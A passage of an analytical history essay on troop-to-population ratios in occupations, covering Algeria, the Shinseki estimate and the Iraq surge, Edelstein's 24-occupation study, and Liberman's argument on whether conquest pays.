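The strongest evidence for this view came in December 1960, when de Gaulle visited Algeria. Crowds carrying FLN flags filled the streets of Algiers, three years after Massu had destroyed the FLN's network there. Soldiers, police and settlers killed more than a hundred people. The calm since 1957 had been a poor guide to what people wanted, as one would expect from Kuran's account of hidden preferences.

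*Counterinsurgency Force Ratios* contrasts Algeria with Kenya, where Britain used land reform against the Mau Mau rebellion and won with fewer than ten troops per 1,000 inhabitants. But Kneece and colleagues estimate that Britain had 48 troops per 1,000 in the affected part of Kenya, about the same as the French density in Algeria. Politics may have mattered in Kenya, but the case does not show that troop numbers were unimportant. Nationalism alone also cannot explain the timing, because France had put down an Algerian uprising in 1945.

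Others give more weight to diplomacy. From the first day of the war the FLN aimed to make Algeria an international question, and the United Nations took it up in 1955. In February 1958 French aircraft bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef, near an ALN base. The United States and Britain mediated, and the crisis helped bring down the French government and return de Gaulle to power. The historian Matthew Connelly argues in *A Diplomatic Revolution* (2002) that the FLN won its decisive victories abroad. But France ignored hostile votes at the United Nations for years, and its allies never forced it to withdraw.

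French opinion also turned against the war, and the conflict brought down six prime ministers and the Fourth Republic. In a referendum in January 1961, about three-quarters of voters backed self-determination for Algeria. But the public had accepted the sending of conscripts for years, and de Gaulle had himself proposed self-determination more than a year before the vote. Voters made it easier for him to withdraw but may not have forced him to.

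In April 1961 de Gaulle told reporters that Algeria cost France more than it brought in, and that decolonisation was therefore in France's interest. He wanted a modern army with nuclear weapons, and Noulens records that from the 1960s these took priority. Keeping Algeria by consent would also have been expensive, since equal citizenship would have given millions of poor Algerians a claim to French wages and public services. Supporters of French Algeria replied that he was abandoning a war the army had won. But the army could prevent an ALN victory only while it stayed, and there was no sign of when it could safely leave.

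The soldiers and settlers who held Algeria had also become a danger to the government in Paris. Members of the European home guard joined an armed revolt in Algiers in January 1960, and the government dissolved the force a month later. In April 1961 Challe and three other retired generals seized Algiers to keep Algeria French. Their coup collapsed within days, partly because many conscripts refused to follow them. Hume's point that a ruler must keep the good opinion of his guards applied to an elected government and its army.

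### What one war can show about numbers

Algeria is better evidence than Vietnam that a high troop density does not guarantee success, because the French fought almost no conventional war there that could have tied up their troops. More troops did help, however. With 5 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants the army could barely hold the roads, and with more than 40 it could garrison most of the north and still launch attacks.

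The timing suggests that how the army used its troops mattered, as well as how many it had. The Musée de l'Armée puts the ALN at about 40,000 men in 1957, and another estimate is about 21,000 for October 1958. French troop numbers rose far less over that period than they had in 1955 and 1956. The main changes were the barriers, the growing use of auxiliaries and the campaign in Algiers. However, the two estimates may count fighters in Tunisia differently, and the barriers would have achieved little without garrisons behind them.

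The French had 470,000 troops against 21,000 guerrillas, a ratio of about 22 to one. In Lawrence's data, governments usually won at such odds, even against broadly popular insurgencies. Algeria was therefore an exception if it counts as a defeat, though Kneece and colleagues scored it as indecisive. France's manpower problem in 1960 was less the number of troops in place than how long the country would keep replacing them.

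France also had advantages that few occupiers have. Algeria lay just across the Mediterranean, nearly a million settlers supplied officials and part-time soldiers, and the French had governed the country for more than a century. France had about 45 million people, almost five for every inhabitant of Algeria, so the 470,000 troops were only about 1 per cent of its population. To reach the same ratio of troops to inhabitants in a country as populous as itself, France would have had to send 5 per cent of its population.

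## Case history: Iraq after the 2003 invasion and the Shinseki estimate

The United States had far more people to draw on for Iraq than France had for Algeria. It had about 290 million people in 2003, nearly 12 for every Iraqi, but no conscription. It sent about 0.05 per cent of its population, while France had sent 1 per cent to Algeria. Before the invasion, officials in Washington argued publicly about whether a force of roughly that size could control Iraq.

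American and British troops invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, and Baghdad fell on 9 April. The two countries were legally the occupying powers until June 2004, when they handed sovereignty to an interim Iraqi government. Foreign troops stayed with that government's consent but did much the same work as before.

### The exchange of February 2003

The dispute began on 25 February 2003, at a hearing on the next year's defence budget. The notice for the hearing lists General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, among the witnesses (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2003). Giggenheim (2003) reports for the Associated Press that Senator Carl Levin asked Shinseki about the size of an occupation force. Shinseki declined to give a number, saying he would rely on the commanders in the region. When Levin asked for a range, Shinseki said "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers",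 which he likened to what the United States had already mobilised. He pointed to Iraq's size and to ethnic tensions that could cause further trouble.

Shinseki's answer, "several hundred thousand", was vaguer than its later fame suggests. Pentagon officials put the American forces then in the region at about 200,000, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the military expected to have roughly 250,000 available for the war. The Los Angeles Times' *A Huge Postwar Force Seen* (2003) took Shinseki to mean a force approaching that size, but the phrase could also mean 300,000 or more. His spokesman first called the figure a rough estimate and later said the general stood by it.

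Two days after the hearing, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told the House Budget Committee that such predictions were "wildly off the mark". The transcript, *Department of Defense Budget Priorities for Fiscal Year 2004* (2003), records his reasons. He found it hard to conceive that keeping order would take more forces than winning the war. He said that the Kurdish north had stayed reasonably stable since American ground troops left in 1991, and that Iraq had no record of the fighting between ethnic militias that had made large peacekeeping forces necessary in Bosnia. He expected other countries to contribute troops and thought Iraqis could provide much of the manpower. He was also reasonably certain that Iraqis would greet the Americans as liberators.

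Wolfowitz's first reason contradicts Quinlivan's argument that the work grows with the population, not with the enemy's strength. It also doesn't fit the Philippines, where American troop numbers had peaked well after the conventional war. The Kurdish example was weak too, because the Kurds governed themselves, had their own armed forces and saw the Americans as protectors. Even so, their two main parties had fought each other in the mid-1990s.

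The argument about Iraqi manpower was much stronger, because every successful case in the planning literature that faced serious resistance had relied heavily on local forces. Wolfowitz said some Iraqi units would serve again once the Americans had removed their leaders loyal to Saddam Hussein's ruling Baath Party.

He also argued that nobody could predict the requirement, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence that Shinseki's figure was wrong. Part of his objection was political. He said official numbers would become part of declared policy just when the United States was assembling a coalition. That made a high figure unwelcome to him, whether or not it was accurate.

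On the same day, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, called the idea of several hundred thousand American troops "far off the mark". He argued that other countries had already offered forces to help stabilise Iraq. Schmitt (2003), in *Pentagon Contradicts General on Iraq Occupation Force's Size*, reported that Pentagon officials expected to need about 100,000 Americans and tens of thousands of allied troops.

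### The other estimates

Shinseki's figure was not unusually high. In 1999 US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, ran a war game called Desert Crossing about what would follow Saddam's fall. General Anthony Zinni, who led the command, later said that his plan had called for 400,000 troops (Strother 2006, *Post-Saddam Iraq*). He wanted to "flood the towns and villages" at once, because he expected security to be the first problem. An early version of the war plan by his successor, General Tommy Franks, still called for 385,000. Rumsfeld insisted on a sharp reduction and approved about 160,000.

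*America's Role in Nation-Building*, a RAND study by Dobbins et al., estimated that Iraq would need about 258,000 foreign troops to match the troop density of the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia, and about 526,000 to match Kosovo's. Quinlivan's 2003 essay put the requirement at 500,000. Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation from May 2003, wrote in his memoir that he sent Rumsfeld a summary of a RAND draft recommending around half a million troops and never received a reply.

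| Estimate | Troops | Per 1,000 Iraqis |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon officials, February 2003 (Americans only) | 100,000 | 4 |
| Shinseki, if he meant the force then assembling | 200,000 to 250,000 | 8 to 10 |
| RAND, at Bosnia's density | 258,000 | 10 |
| Franks's early war plan | 385,000 | 15 |
| Zinni's plan | 400,000 | 16 |
| Quinlivan | 500,000 | 20 |
| RAND, at Kosovo's density | 526,000 | 21 |

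Only the figures from the Pentagon officials and the generals were forecasts made before the war, since Quinlivan and RAND published after Baghdad had fallen. The methods also differed. Zinni and Franks were planning an invasion and its aftermath together, while the RAND figures depend almost entirely on which Balkan mission is chosen for comparison.

The players of Desert Crossing were not optimistic even with more troops. They warned that rival groups would bid for power, that Iraq might fragment along religious or ethnic lines, and that restoring order might not be enough if Iraqis saw the new government as subservient to outsiders. CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems* quotes Thomas Blanton, whose archive obtained the documents, as concluding that 400,000 troops would still have left a failed state. The game is good evidence that American officials had thought of these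 dangers, but weaker evidence of what 400,000 soldiers would have achieved, because its results reflect only what the players expected.

### Too few to guard Baghdad

The United States had 148,000 troops to occupy Iraq after the invasion, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative-journalism organisation. That is about six per 1,000 Iraqis, less than half McGrath's average of 13.26 for successful operations. Allied contingents added less than one per 1,000.

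When the government collapsed, the police left their posts. Crowds looted ministries, hospitals, power stations and the national museum. By the Americans' count, they gutted 17 of the 23 ministry buildings in Baghdad. American soldiers guarded the Oil Ministry but few other sites. Many army depots were also left unguarded. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2007 that American forces had not adequately secured Iraq's ammunition sites, and that insurgents were using the looted explosives in roadside bombs.

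At McGrath's figure of 4.1 police officers per 1,000 residents, ordinary policing in Baghdad, a city of about 5 million, would have taken more than 20,000 officers, or one in seven of all the American troops in Iraq. The rest would have had to secure the other cities, the borders, the supply routes and the depots, and hunt for members of the old government. The shortage of troops was only part of the failure, however. Most units in Baghdad had no orders to stop looters, and a larger force without such orders would also have stood by.

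### The dissolution of the Iraqi army

On 23 May 2003 Bremer issued Coalition Provisional Authority Order 2, which dissolved the Iraqi army, the Republican Guard, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. A week earlier, in Order 1, he had barred senior Baath Party members from public employment. The army had about 385,000 men on paper. In March President George W. Bush had approved a plan to keep part of it and use it for reconstruction, and American officers in Baghdad were already talking to Iraqi commanders about bringing their men back.

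Bremer has defended the decision in his memoir and in newspaper articles. He argued that by May there was no army left to disband, because the soldiers had gone home and looters had stripped the barracks down to the plumbing. Most conscripts were Shia, Iraq's largest religious community, while Sunni Arabs dominated the officer corps. He also argued that recalling the officers would have alarmed the Shia and the Kurds, both of whom the army had massacred, and might have turned them against the occupation.

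His critics reply that soldiers who had gone home could have returned for pay. The occupation authority offered them monthly stipends only after weeks of protests, during which American troops shot and killed two former soldiers. By then it had told hundreds of thousands of armed and trained men that they had no future in the new state. An unknown number of them joined the insurgency.

The decision greatly reduced the potential size of the occupying force. Wolfowitz's forecast had depended on Iraqi units, which the US government's representative abolished 12 weeks later. If half of the 385,000 men had returned, they and the 148,000 Americans would have made a force of about 340,000, or 13.6 per 1,000 inhabitants, almost exactly McGrath's average. Without them the density stayed near six. This calculation is generous because it counts a defeated conscript as equal to an American soldier. The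 French in Algeria did not trust many of their auxiliaries to keep rifles overnight.

The replacement army was to have about 40,000 men and take two years to build. Until it was ready, foreign soldiers had to take its place.

### The insurgency, 2003–2006

Attacks on American troops increased through the summer of 2003, and in August a truck bomb destroyed the United Nations headquarters in Baghdad. Sunni insurgents, including former soldiers, fought the Americans and the new government, and al-Qaeda in Iraq also bombed Shia civilians. Shia militias, above all the Mahdi Army of the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, fought Sunnis, Americans and sometimes each other. In April 2004, with Sunni and Shia fighters both in revolt, the Pentagon extended the tours of 20,000 soldiers who were about to go home, as the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank critical of the war, noted at the time.

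*Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012), the most thorough study of this period, reports that American troop strength averaged 135,000 to 140,000 from August 2003 to February 2007. In February 2006 al-Qaeda in Iraq bombed the Golden Dome Mosque in Samarra, a Shia shrine, and the sectarian killing grew into a civil war. By August civilian deaths averaged more than 1,500 a month, and by late autumn the Americans were losing almost 100 dead and 700 wounded a month.

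The study also shows how a shortage of troops left local allies exposed to attack. Between 2004 and early 2006, Sunni tribes tried at least four times to break with al-Qaeda and work with the Americans. In 2004 the Albu Nimr, a large tribe in the western province of Anbar, offered men as police. The Americans assigned them a dozen special forces soldiers, because the other troops in the province were busy with the fighting in Fallujah. Al-Qaeda killed many of the tribesmen, and the alliance collapsed. In January 2006 al-Qaeda bombed a police recruitment drive, killing 70 people, and within weeks it had killed almost half the elders who had founded another such movement. Biddle and colleagues conclude that in at least three of the four attempts, the decisive cause of failure was that the tribes could not withstand the counterattacks.

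More soldiers alone might not have made the four attempts succeed. During two of the attempts, the Americans had 150,000 to 155,000 troops in Iraq, more than usual, but kept most of them in large fortified bases and sent them out on patrol in vehicles.

### The surge and its density

On 10 January 2007 Bush announced that he would send roughly 30,000 more soldiers to Iraq, a reinforcement soon known as the surge. He also appointed a new commander, General David Petraeus, who moved troops out of the large bases into small posts among the population and had them patrol on foot. The Middle East Forum's *Assessing the Surge in Iraq* reports that most of the five additional brigades went to the Baghdad area, and that the tactics called for 20 to 25 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants.

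The surge increased the total force in Iraq only slightly. Before it, there were about 155,000 foreign troops and 323,000 Iraqi soldiers and police. The 30,000 additional Americans, plus 37,000 Iraqis recruited by September 2007, raised the total by 14 per cent to 545,000. Biddle and colleagues point out that numbers alone could have made the surge decisive only if the earlier troop density happened to be just below some critical threshold.

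Kneece and colleagues estimate that American, allied and Iraqi forces peaked at 20 per 1,000 people across the whole country. Another estimate, which adds the Sons of Iraq, is about 25. These local Sunni militias had 100,000 members by the end of 2007, and the Americans paid each fighter 300 dollars a month. The figures in *Testing the Surge* reproduce both estimates, depending on whom one counts.

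| Population used | Without the Sons of Iraq (545,000) | With the Sons of Iraq (645,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million (a later national figure) | 18 | 22 |
| 27 million (roughly the population in 2007) | 20 | 24 |
| 24 million (leaving out the Kurdish provinces) | 23 | 27 |

The same security effort therefore amounts to anything from 18 per 1,000, which is below the Army manual's minimum, to 27 per 1,000, which is above its recommended range. None of these figures includes contractors. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office counted at least 190,000 contractors in Iraq and the neighbouring countries, about one for every member of the American forces there. Most did cooking, driving or construction work that soldiers had done in earlier wars.

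The totals also include forces of very different quality. An independent commission set up by Congress reported in September 2007 that the Iraqi police could not protect neighbourhoods from insurgents and that sectarian loyalties compromised the National Police. An Iraqi Sunni might reasonably have seen some of those policemen as a threat.

### Why the violence fell

American military deaths fell from 126 in May 2007 to 23 in December, and monthly civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 to around 500. For the three years from June 2008, an average of fewer than 11 Americans and about 200 civilians died each month. Supporters of the surge credited the extra troops and Petraeus's methods. Others credited the Awakening, the movement of Sunni tribes and insurgents against al-Qaeda that began in Anbar in autumn 2006 and grew into the Sons of Iraq. A third group argued that violence fell because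 sectarian cleansing had already separated Sunnis and Shia who once lived in mixed neighbourhoods.

Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro tried to separate these explanations using military records of 193,264 violent incidents between 2004 and 2008 and interviews with 70 coalition officers. Their study compared places and months within a single war, as the 2009 seminar on force ratios had recommended, whereas Friedman's earlier study covered 171 campaigns.

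They found little support for the cleansing explanation. Much of the violence had taken place in Anbar, which was almost entirely Sunni, so there were few mixed areas to separate. In Baghdad, the fighting continued after a neighbourhood became uniformly Shia, because the Mahdi Army used it as a base for attacking the next one, even where that was solidly Sunni. By mid-2007 the Mahdi Army had driven the Sunnis out of perhaps half of a district of 1.5 million people, and it could have continued.

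Some writers dispute this account of Baghdad. Musings on Iraq's *Critique of "Testing The Surge," Article Misses Major Factors That Reduced Violence*, a 2012 blog post, objects that the article treated the fighting there as an unrelenting battle for territory. Small Wars Journal's *Why Did Violence Decline During the US "Surge" in Iraq?* lists the Shia victory in the civil war among the critical causes. Biddle and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that the Sunnis feared the Mahdi Army at least as much as the surge. If so, cleansing reduced the violence indirectly, by giving the losing side a reason to seek American protection.

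"Testing the Surge" compares the effects of the surge and the Awakening by using the different times at which the Sons of Iraq formed in different places. It covers 38 local areas with known formation dates, each under one American unit. For each area, it expresses monthly violence as a percentage of that area's worst month, then fits one straight line to the three months before the Sons of Iraq formed and another to the three months after. If the surge had been enough by itself, violence should already have been falling steeply before the local fighters changed sides.

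Violence had been falling by an average of 2.5 percentage points a month, and afterwards it fell by 5.8. The trend improved in 24 of the 38 areas. In the 19 areas where violence had been rising, it went from an average rise of 7.1 points a month to an average fall of 9.8. The last surge brigade left in July 2008, 17 months after the first arrived. If violence had fallen by two points a month, it would have dropped by about a third of its peak in that time. The authors estimate that reaching the actual level would have taken more than three years at surge strength.

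They concluded that neither cause was sufficient on its own. The Awakening took many insurgents out of the fight and revealed who and where the others were, while American troops kept the defectors alive. This also weakened the Mahdi Army, since Shia civilians needed its protection less and American units were free to attack it. Sadr declared a ceasefire in August 2007.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of the Sons of Iraq from that of anything else that changed in an area in the same months, such as the arrival of more American troops. Local leaders may also have come forward where they thought al-Qaeda was already losing. The paper argues that the insurgents did not look beaten, because violence still averaged 97 per cent of its pre-surge level when the Sons of Iraq formed. But all 70 interviewees were coalition officers, and the paper acknowledges that it has no systematic evidence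 of what the Sunnis were thinking.

Researchers also disagree about when violence began to fall. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, used the same kind of military records and found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. Biddle and colleagues date the decline in total incidents to May 2007, when the reinforcements were still arriving, but they also found that violence began to fall eight months earlier in Sunni areas than in mixed ones. The Awakening explains an early peak better than the surge does.

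Troops quickly reduced violence in parts of Diyala province, north-east of Baghdad, without the Sons of Iraq. From November 2007, about 25,000 Americans and 50,000 Iraqi soldiers and police swept the area. They numbered roughly 55 to 60 per 1,000 inhabitants, more than three times the national density and comparable to the French density in Algeria. Holding all of Iraq that densely would have taken about 1.5 million people.

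The Sons of Iraq were far cheaper, since paying 100,000 men 300 dollars a month costs 360 million dollars a year. But the Americans could not have bought this help in 2003, before al-Qaeda had alienated the tribes and the Mahdi Army had frightened them. The payments also did not make the men loyal to the Iraqi state. They signed contracts with American officers, and many of their leaders wanted the Iraqi army and police kept out of their areas. The Americans left in December 2011. In June 2014 the Islamic State, the successor of al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul, the largest city in the north, when a government garrison that far outnumbered its fighters fled.

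### Cost and deaths

Before the invasion, the Pentagon estimated that the war and its immediate aftermath would cost 60 to 95 billion dollars. The Congressional Research Service calculated in 2014 that Congress had provided 815 billion for operations in Iraq, nearly nine times the upper estimate. That total excludes interest on the debt and most of the future cost of caring for veterans.

About 4,500 American service members died and 32,000 were wounded. Estimates of Iraqi deaths vary with the method. Biddle and colleagues identified the district for 59,245 civilian deaths between March 2003 and June 2009, using records that Iraq Body Count compiled from the media, hospitals and morgues. This is a minimum, because many deaths never reached such records. The Iraq Family Health Survey, a household survey by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization, estimated 151,000 violent deaths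 by June 2006, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. A household survey that Amy Hagopian and colleagues published in *PLOS Medicine* in 2013 estimated about 405,000 deaths by mid-2011 beyond those expected without the war. Its range was 48,000 to 751,000, so it gives only a rough idea of the toll.

### Whether events proved Shinseki right

Many officials came to agree with Shinseki. Robert Gates, who replaced Rumsfeld, told the Senate in 2006 that there had been "clearly insufficient troops" to control Iraq after the invasion. An official Army history concluded that the force was large enough to destroy the regime but not to replace it with the state the United States wanted. A RAND study for the Army, finished in 2005 and withheld until reporters and members of Congress pressed for it, found that the disorder after Saddam's fall had allowed the insurgency to become established. It blamed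 the assumptions, made at the highest levels of government, that few troops would be necessary and that they would not be an occupying force.

The total manpower also ended up in the range Shinseki named. In late 2007, when the violence fell, the foreign and Iraqi forces together had about 545,000 people. Wolfowitz was right that Iraqis could supply most of them, but this took four years, during which a civil war broke out, and many of the Iraqis could not do the job.

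The same history can also support the view that policy mattered more than troop numbers. Zinni wanted a civilian authority with offices in all 18 provinces, but Strother notes that the actual one was established only in Baghdad. Bremer's two orders alienated the people best able to organise resistance, and the most successful change of the war came with only a 14 per cent increase in manpower. On this view, 300,000 soldiers following the policies of 2003 would have faced much the same insurgency.

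That may be true of the insurgency's causes, but it underrates the need for soldiers in the first weeks. The ministries and ammunition depots needed guards in April 2003, before Bremer had arrived. The tribes that turned against al-Qaeda in 2004 and 2005 needed protection whatever the government in Baghdad was doing. Troops and policy were also partly substitutes, because dissolving the Iraqi army greatly increased the number of foreigners the occupation needed. The case for a larger force in the first months is therefore strong, but it is much less certain that one would have prevented the war that followed.

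If Shinseki had won the argument, the government would still have had to find the troops. Keeping 300,000 in Iraq on 12-month tours, with 12 months at home between tours, would have taken 600,000 in rotation. The whole active Army had about 500,000 soldiers, including those in its schools and headquarters. Marines and reservists could have covered part of the difference for a year or two. The Army struggled to keep even 150,000 in the field. For the surge, Gates lengthened its tours from 12 months to 15 and promised 12 months at home between them, so the same units could keep about a ninth more soldiers in the field.

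## Comparisons of occupations by aim and outcome

In *Occupational Hazards* (2004), the Georgetown University political scientist David Edelstein compared 24 occupations since the Napoleonic Wars to find out why some succeed and others fail. Commentators on Iraq mostly cited Germany and Japan after 1945, and he objected that a valid study has to include failures too. His 2008 book of the same name extended the list to 26.

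### Edelstein's 24 occupations

Edelstein's list leaves out United Nations missions, which inhabitants often welcome, and short interventions such as the American landing in the Dominican Republic in 1965. It contains only occupiers that meant from the start to leave, which excludes colonies such as Algeria and also Nazi rule in France, where Germany intended to keep control. His results may therefore not hold for an occupier that intends to stay.

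He judged each occupation by whether its long-term gains justified the burden on the occupier, which included money spent, lives lost, troops unavailable for other uses and any rivalry the occupation provoked with other powers. The gains had to last well after the troops went home. By this measure, seven occupations succeeded, four had mixed results and 13 failed.

Edelstein attributed the failures to the fact that an occupier needs years to build a government it can safely leave behind, but the longer it stays, the more the inhabitants resent it and the more its own public wants to withdraw. He argued that three conditions make both sides more patient: the inhabitants see that they need help, they and the occupier fear the same outside enemy, and they believe the occupier's promise to leave.

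| Condition | Cases | Succeeded | Mixed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants needed help to rebuild | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Partly | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Did not | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shared outside threat | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No such threat | 11 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Threat from groups inside the territory | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Credible promise to leave | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly credible | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
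| Not credible | 12 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

A destructive defeat leaves people needing help, because it discredits the old regime and makes them dependent on whoever can feed them. Edelstein contrasts Japan, which the war had ruined, with southern Korea, which had suffered little damage and wanted independence after decades of Japanese rule. The American army occupied both and found the Japanese far easier to win over.

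Occupiers find it hard to make a credible promise to leave. An occupier in firm control loses little by breaking a deadline, and if people believe the deadline, its opponents can wait. By one count, British governments declared nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907 that they intended to leave Egypt, but Britain stayed until 1954. Edelstein preferred a gradual handover that depends on good behaviour. In Italy, the Allies returned southern districts to Italian officials as the front moved north, so Italians further north could see what cooperation would bring.

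### One war supplies most of the successes

Outside threat has the strongest link with success in Edelstein's data. If the seven successes had been spread at random among the 24 cases, the chance of six or more falling in the seven threatened territories would have been about 1 in 2,900. But that calculation treats the occupations as independent, and all seven occupations of threatened territories began between 1943 and 1945. In most of them, the shared threat Edelstein identifies was the Soviet Union. They also shared the end of a world war, the total defeat of the Axis powers and the start of a rivalry in which both superpowers spent heavily on their allies. His data are not enough to show which of these factors mattered.

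Edelstein suggested that occupations that try to remake a country's politics and economy may do better than those that seek only security, but his evidence for this depends on eight occupations that began between 1943 and 1945. Nine of the 17 ambitious occupations had full or mixed success, compared with two of the seven security occupations. Without the eight, all of which were ambitious, two of the remaining nine ambitious occupations had mixed results and none fully succeeded.

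Some of Edelstein's verdicts are open to dispute. He scored the American conquest of the Philippines as a failure because it was long and costly and antagonised Japan, but McGrath counted it as a success. He also scored the British occupation of Egypt as a failure, while the historian Niall Ferguson regards it as a success. Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979, and Hun Sen, who became prime minister in the government it installed, led the country for most of the next four decades. Edelstein scored this occupation as a failure too, partly because a United Nations mission had to stabilise the country afterwards. Counting all three as successes would give unthreatened territories four successes in 17 cases instead of one, which would weaken the link between threat and success but not eliminate it.

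Edelstein called his judgements inherently subjective but thought that changing a few marginal cases would not alter his conclusions. He also conceded that his conditions are effects of success as well as causes, since people are more likely to trust an occupier who is succeeding. Three conditions with three possible values each make 27 combinations, and he had only 24 cases, which are too few and too different from one another to measure the separate effect of each condition.

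A few dissimilar cases are mainly useful for ruling out sweeping claims, such as that enough troops guarantee success. The table lists approximate populations at the time and Edelstein's figures for foreign troops, which he offers only as representative.

| Occupation | Foreign troops | Population | Per 1,000 | Edelstein's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 1915–34 | 2,000 | 2 million | 1 | Failure |
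| South Korea, 1945–48 | 25,000 | 19 million | 1.3 | Mixed |
| Japan, 1945–52 | 450,000 | 72 million | 6 | Success |
| West Germany, 1945–52 | 400,000 | 45 million | 9 | Success |
| Philippines, 1898–1945 | 70,000 | 7 million | 10 | Failure |
| Cuba, 1898–1902 | 45,000 | 1.6 million | 28 | Failure |
| Cambodia, 1979–89 | 180,000 | 6.5 million | 28 | Failure |

The two densest forces in the table failed, and neither of the two successes reached half the rule of 20 per 1,000. The verdicts of success or failure do not measure whether the occupier controlled the territory. Five of Edelstein's 13 failures lasted 18 years or more. In Haiti, about 2,000 Americans and a local gendarmerie under Marine officers held the country for 19 years and put down a major revolt. That occupation counts as a failure because Haiti was still unstable when the Americans left. In Cuba, the Americans withdrew after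 four years and had to come back in 1906.

Austria shows how much the aim affects whether an occupation is judged a success. The Soviet Union occupied the east of the country and the Western powers the rest, and all of them withdrew in 1955, leaving Austria neutral. Edelstein scored the Western occupation as a success because the Austrians had adopted democracy and an open economy, and the Soviet one as a failure because they had rejected communism. The Soviet Union wanted the Austrians to choose communism, and its troops could not make them do that. It did not lack manpower, since it had 200,000 troops in its zone, more than the Western powers had in theirs.

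### Why Germans and Japanese resisted so little

The US Constabulary, with one constable for every 450 Germans, followed a much larger force. According to Quinlivan, nine American divisions occupied the American zone at first, and the US Army organised the Constabulary as a single large division after switching to a police-type occupation in October 1945. In a zone of roughly 17 million people, the ratio implies about 38,000 constables. This figure excludes the other troops the Army kept in Germany.

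West Germany and Japan both fit Edelstein's conditions well. Germans and Japanese depended on the occupiers for food and reconstruction. The United States also signalled that it would leave, by giving Japan a new constitution soon after the war and letting West Germans form a government in 1949. John McCloy, the senior American official in West Germany from 1949 to 1952, recalled that the Americans "could do no wrong" in Berlin, where people most feared the Russians, while Germans elsewhere criticised them.

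The Soviet threat explains the later years better than the first, because resistance would have been most likely in 1945 and 1946, before the Cold War had properly begun. In Japan, the Cold War even weakened support for the Americans among left-wingers and liberals. They had commonly seen the Americans as liberators until 1947, but many became disillusioned when Washington put the struggle with the Soviet Union ahead of its democratic reforms. Fear of the Soviet Union does explain why the United States was willing to pay for a long stay and why conservative leaders such as Prime Minister Yoshida Shigeru wanted its protection.

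The way the war ended probably did more to keep the first years of occupation quiet. Germany and Japan both surrendered formally, and the Japanese emperor told his people to accept defeat. The Allies held millions of German soldiers as prisoners, and Japanese ministries demobilised their own country's army, whereas Iraqi soldiers went home and the Americans then dissolved the Iraqi army. No neighbouring state sheltered a German or Japanese resistance movement, as Tunisia sheltered the Algerian one.

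The occupiers also used what was left of the state. Few Americans knew the Japanese language or culture, so the United States governed Japan through its existing bureaucracy after barring about 200,000 people from public office. In Germany, the occupiers removed Nazis from important posts and at first governed more directly. Edelstein found that the choice of method made little difference, since both occupations succeeded. Indirect rule needs fewer foreign officials, but it works only if local officials carry out their orders. Japan paid twice as much towards the cost of its occupation as it received in American aid.

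A quiet population does not guarantee lasting success. American troops entering the Rhineland after the First World War expected hatred and found hardly any. The Allies had enough soldiers to control the region, but they disagreed about the occupation's purpose and how long to stay, and they left early. Germany became a threat again, so the occupation failed by Edelstein's measure.

### Profiting from a modern economy

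The occupiers Edelstein studied mostly wanted security. Other conquerors wanted what the inhabitants produced, and many scholars believed that nationalism had made such conquests unprofitable, because a modern population would strike, sabotage machines and tie down an army. *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) argued that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. Liberman measured profit as the conqueror's gains from the territory minus the cost of controlling it, and left out the costs of winning it and of fighting other states that objected.

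Liberman argues, contrary to the usual view, that modern societies are easier to control and exploit than agrarian ones. A peasant who grows his own food can avoid an occupier, but a factory worker needs wages and ration cards, so the occupier can force him to choose between working and starving. Railways and telephones let a small police force react quickly. A richer economy also has more to take. Liberman estimated that a surly vassal is worth about half as much as a committed ally, so a conqueror that can put half of its own output into a war can also use about a quarter of the vassal's.

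He tested this on five cases:

- Germany in Belgium and Luxembourg, 1914–18
- France and Belgium in the Ruhr and Rhineland, 1923–24
- the Japanese empire, 1910–45
- Germany in Western Europe, 1940–44
- the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe, 1945–89

By his account, the Germans did not profit from Belgium in the First World War, nor the French from their first months in the Ruhr, because neither was ruthless enough. Nazi Germany was ruthless enough, and it made large gains.

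Evidence from wartime France supports him on the size of the gains. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) uses a model of economic growth to estimate what the payments to Germany cost the French. It finds that the payments required people to consume 16 per cent less for 20 years, and that the drafting of workers to Germany and controls on wages and prices added to the burden. A later version, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), describes the estimates as a lower bound. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports the researchers' conclusion that this was probably the most a victor can extract while leaving a state intact.

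Germany saved manpower by leaving the French state intact. The Vichy government raised the money it paid Germany through taxes, borrowing and the central bank, so the occupiers did not need collectors in every town. The Allies had found it harder to make Germany pay after the First World War. Between 1923 and 1931 they received 50 billion marks, or 83 per cent of one year's German output. France paid much more in about half the time.

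Critics accepted much of this but disputed what it proves. In *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the historian Alex Danchev objected that Liberman had defined profit too narrowly. The invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War, and Hitler's conquests united a coalition that destroyed his state. Liberman acknowledged these consequences. His evidence suggests that conquered people are unlikely to make conquest unprofitable for a ruthless conqueror on their own, but that rival powers often do.

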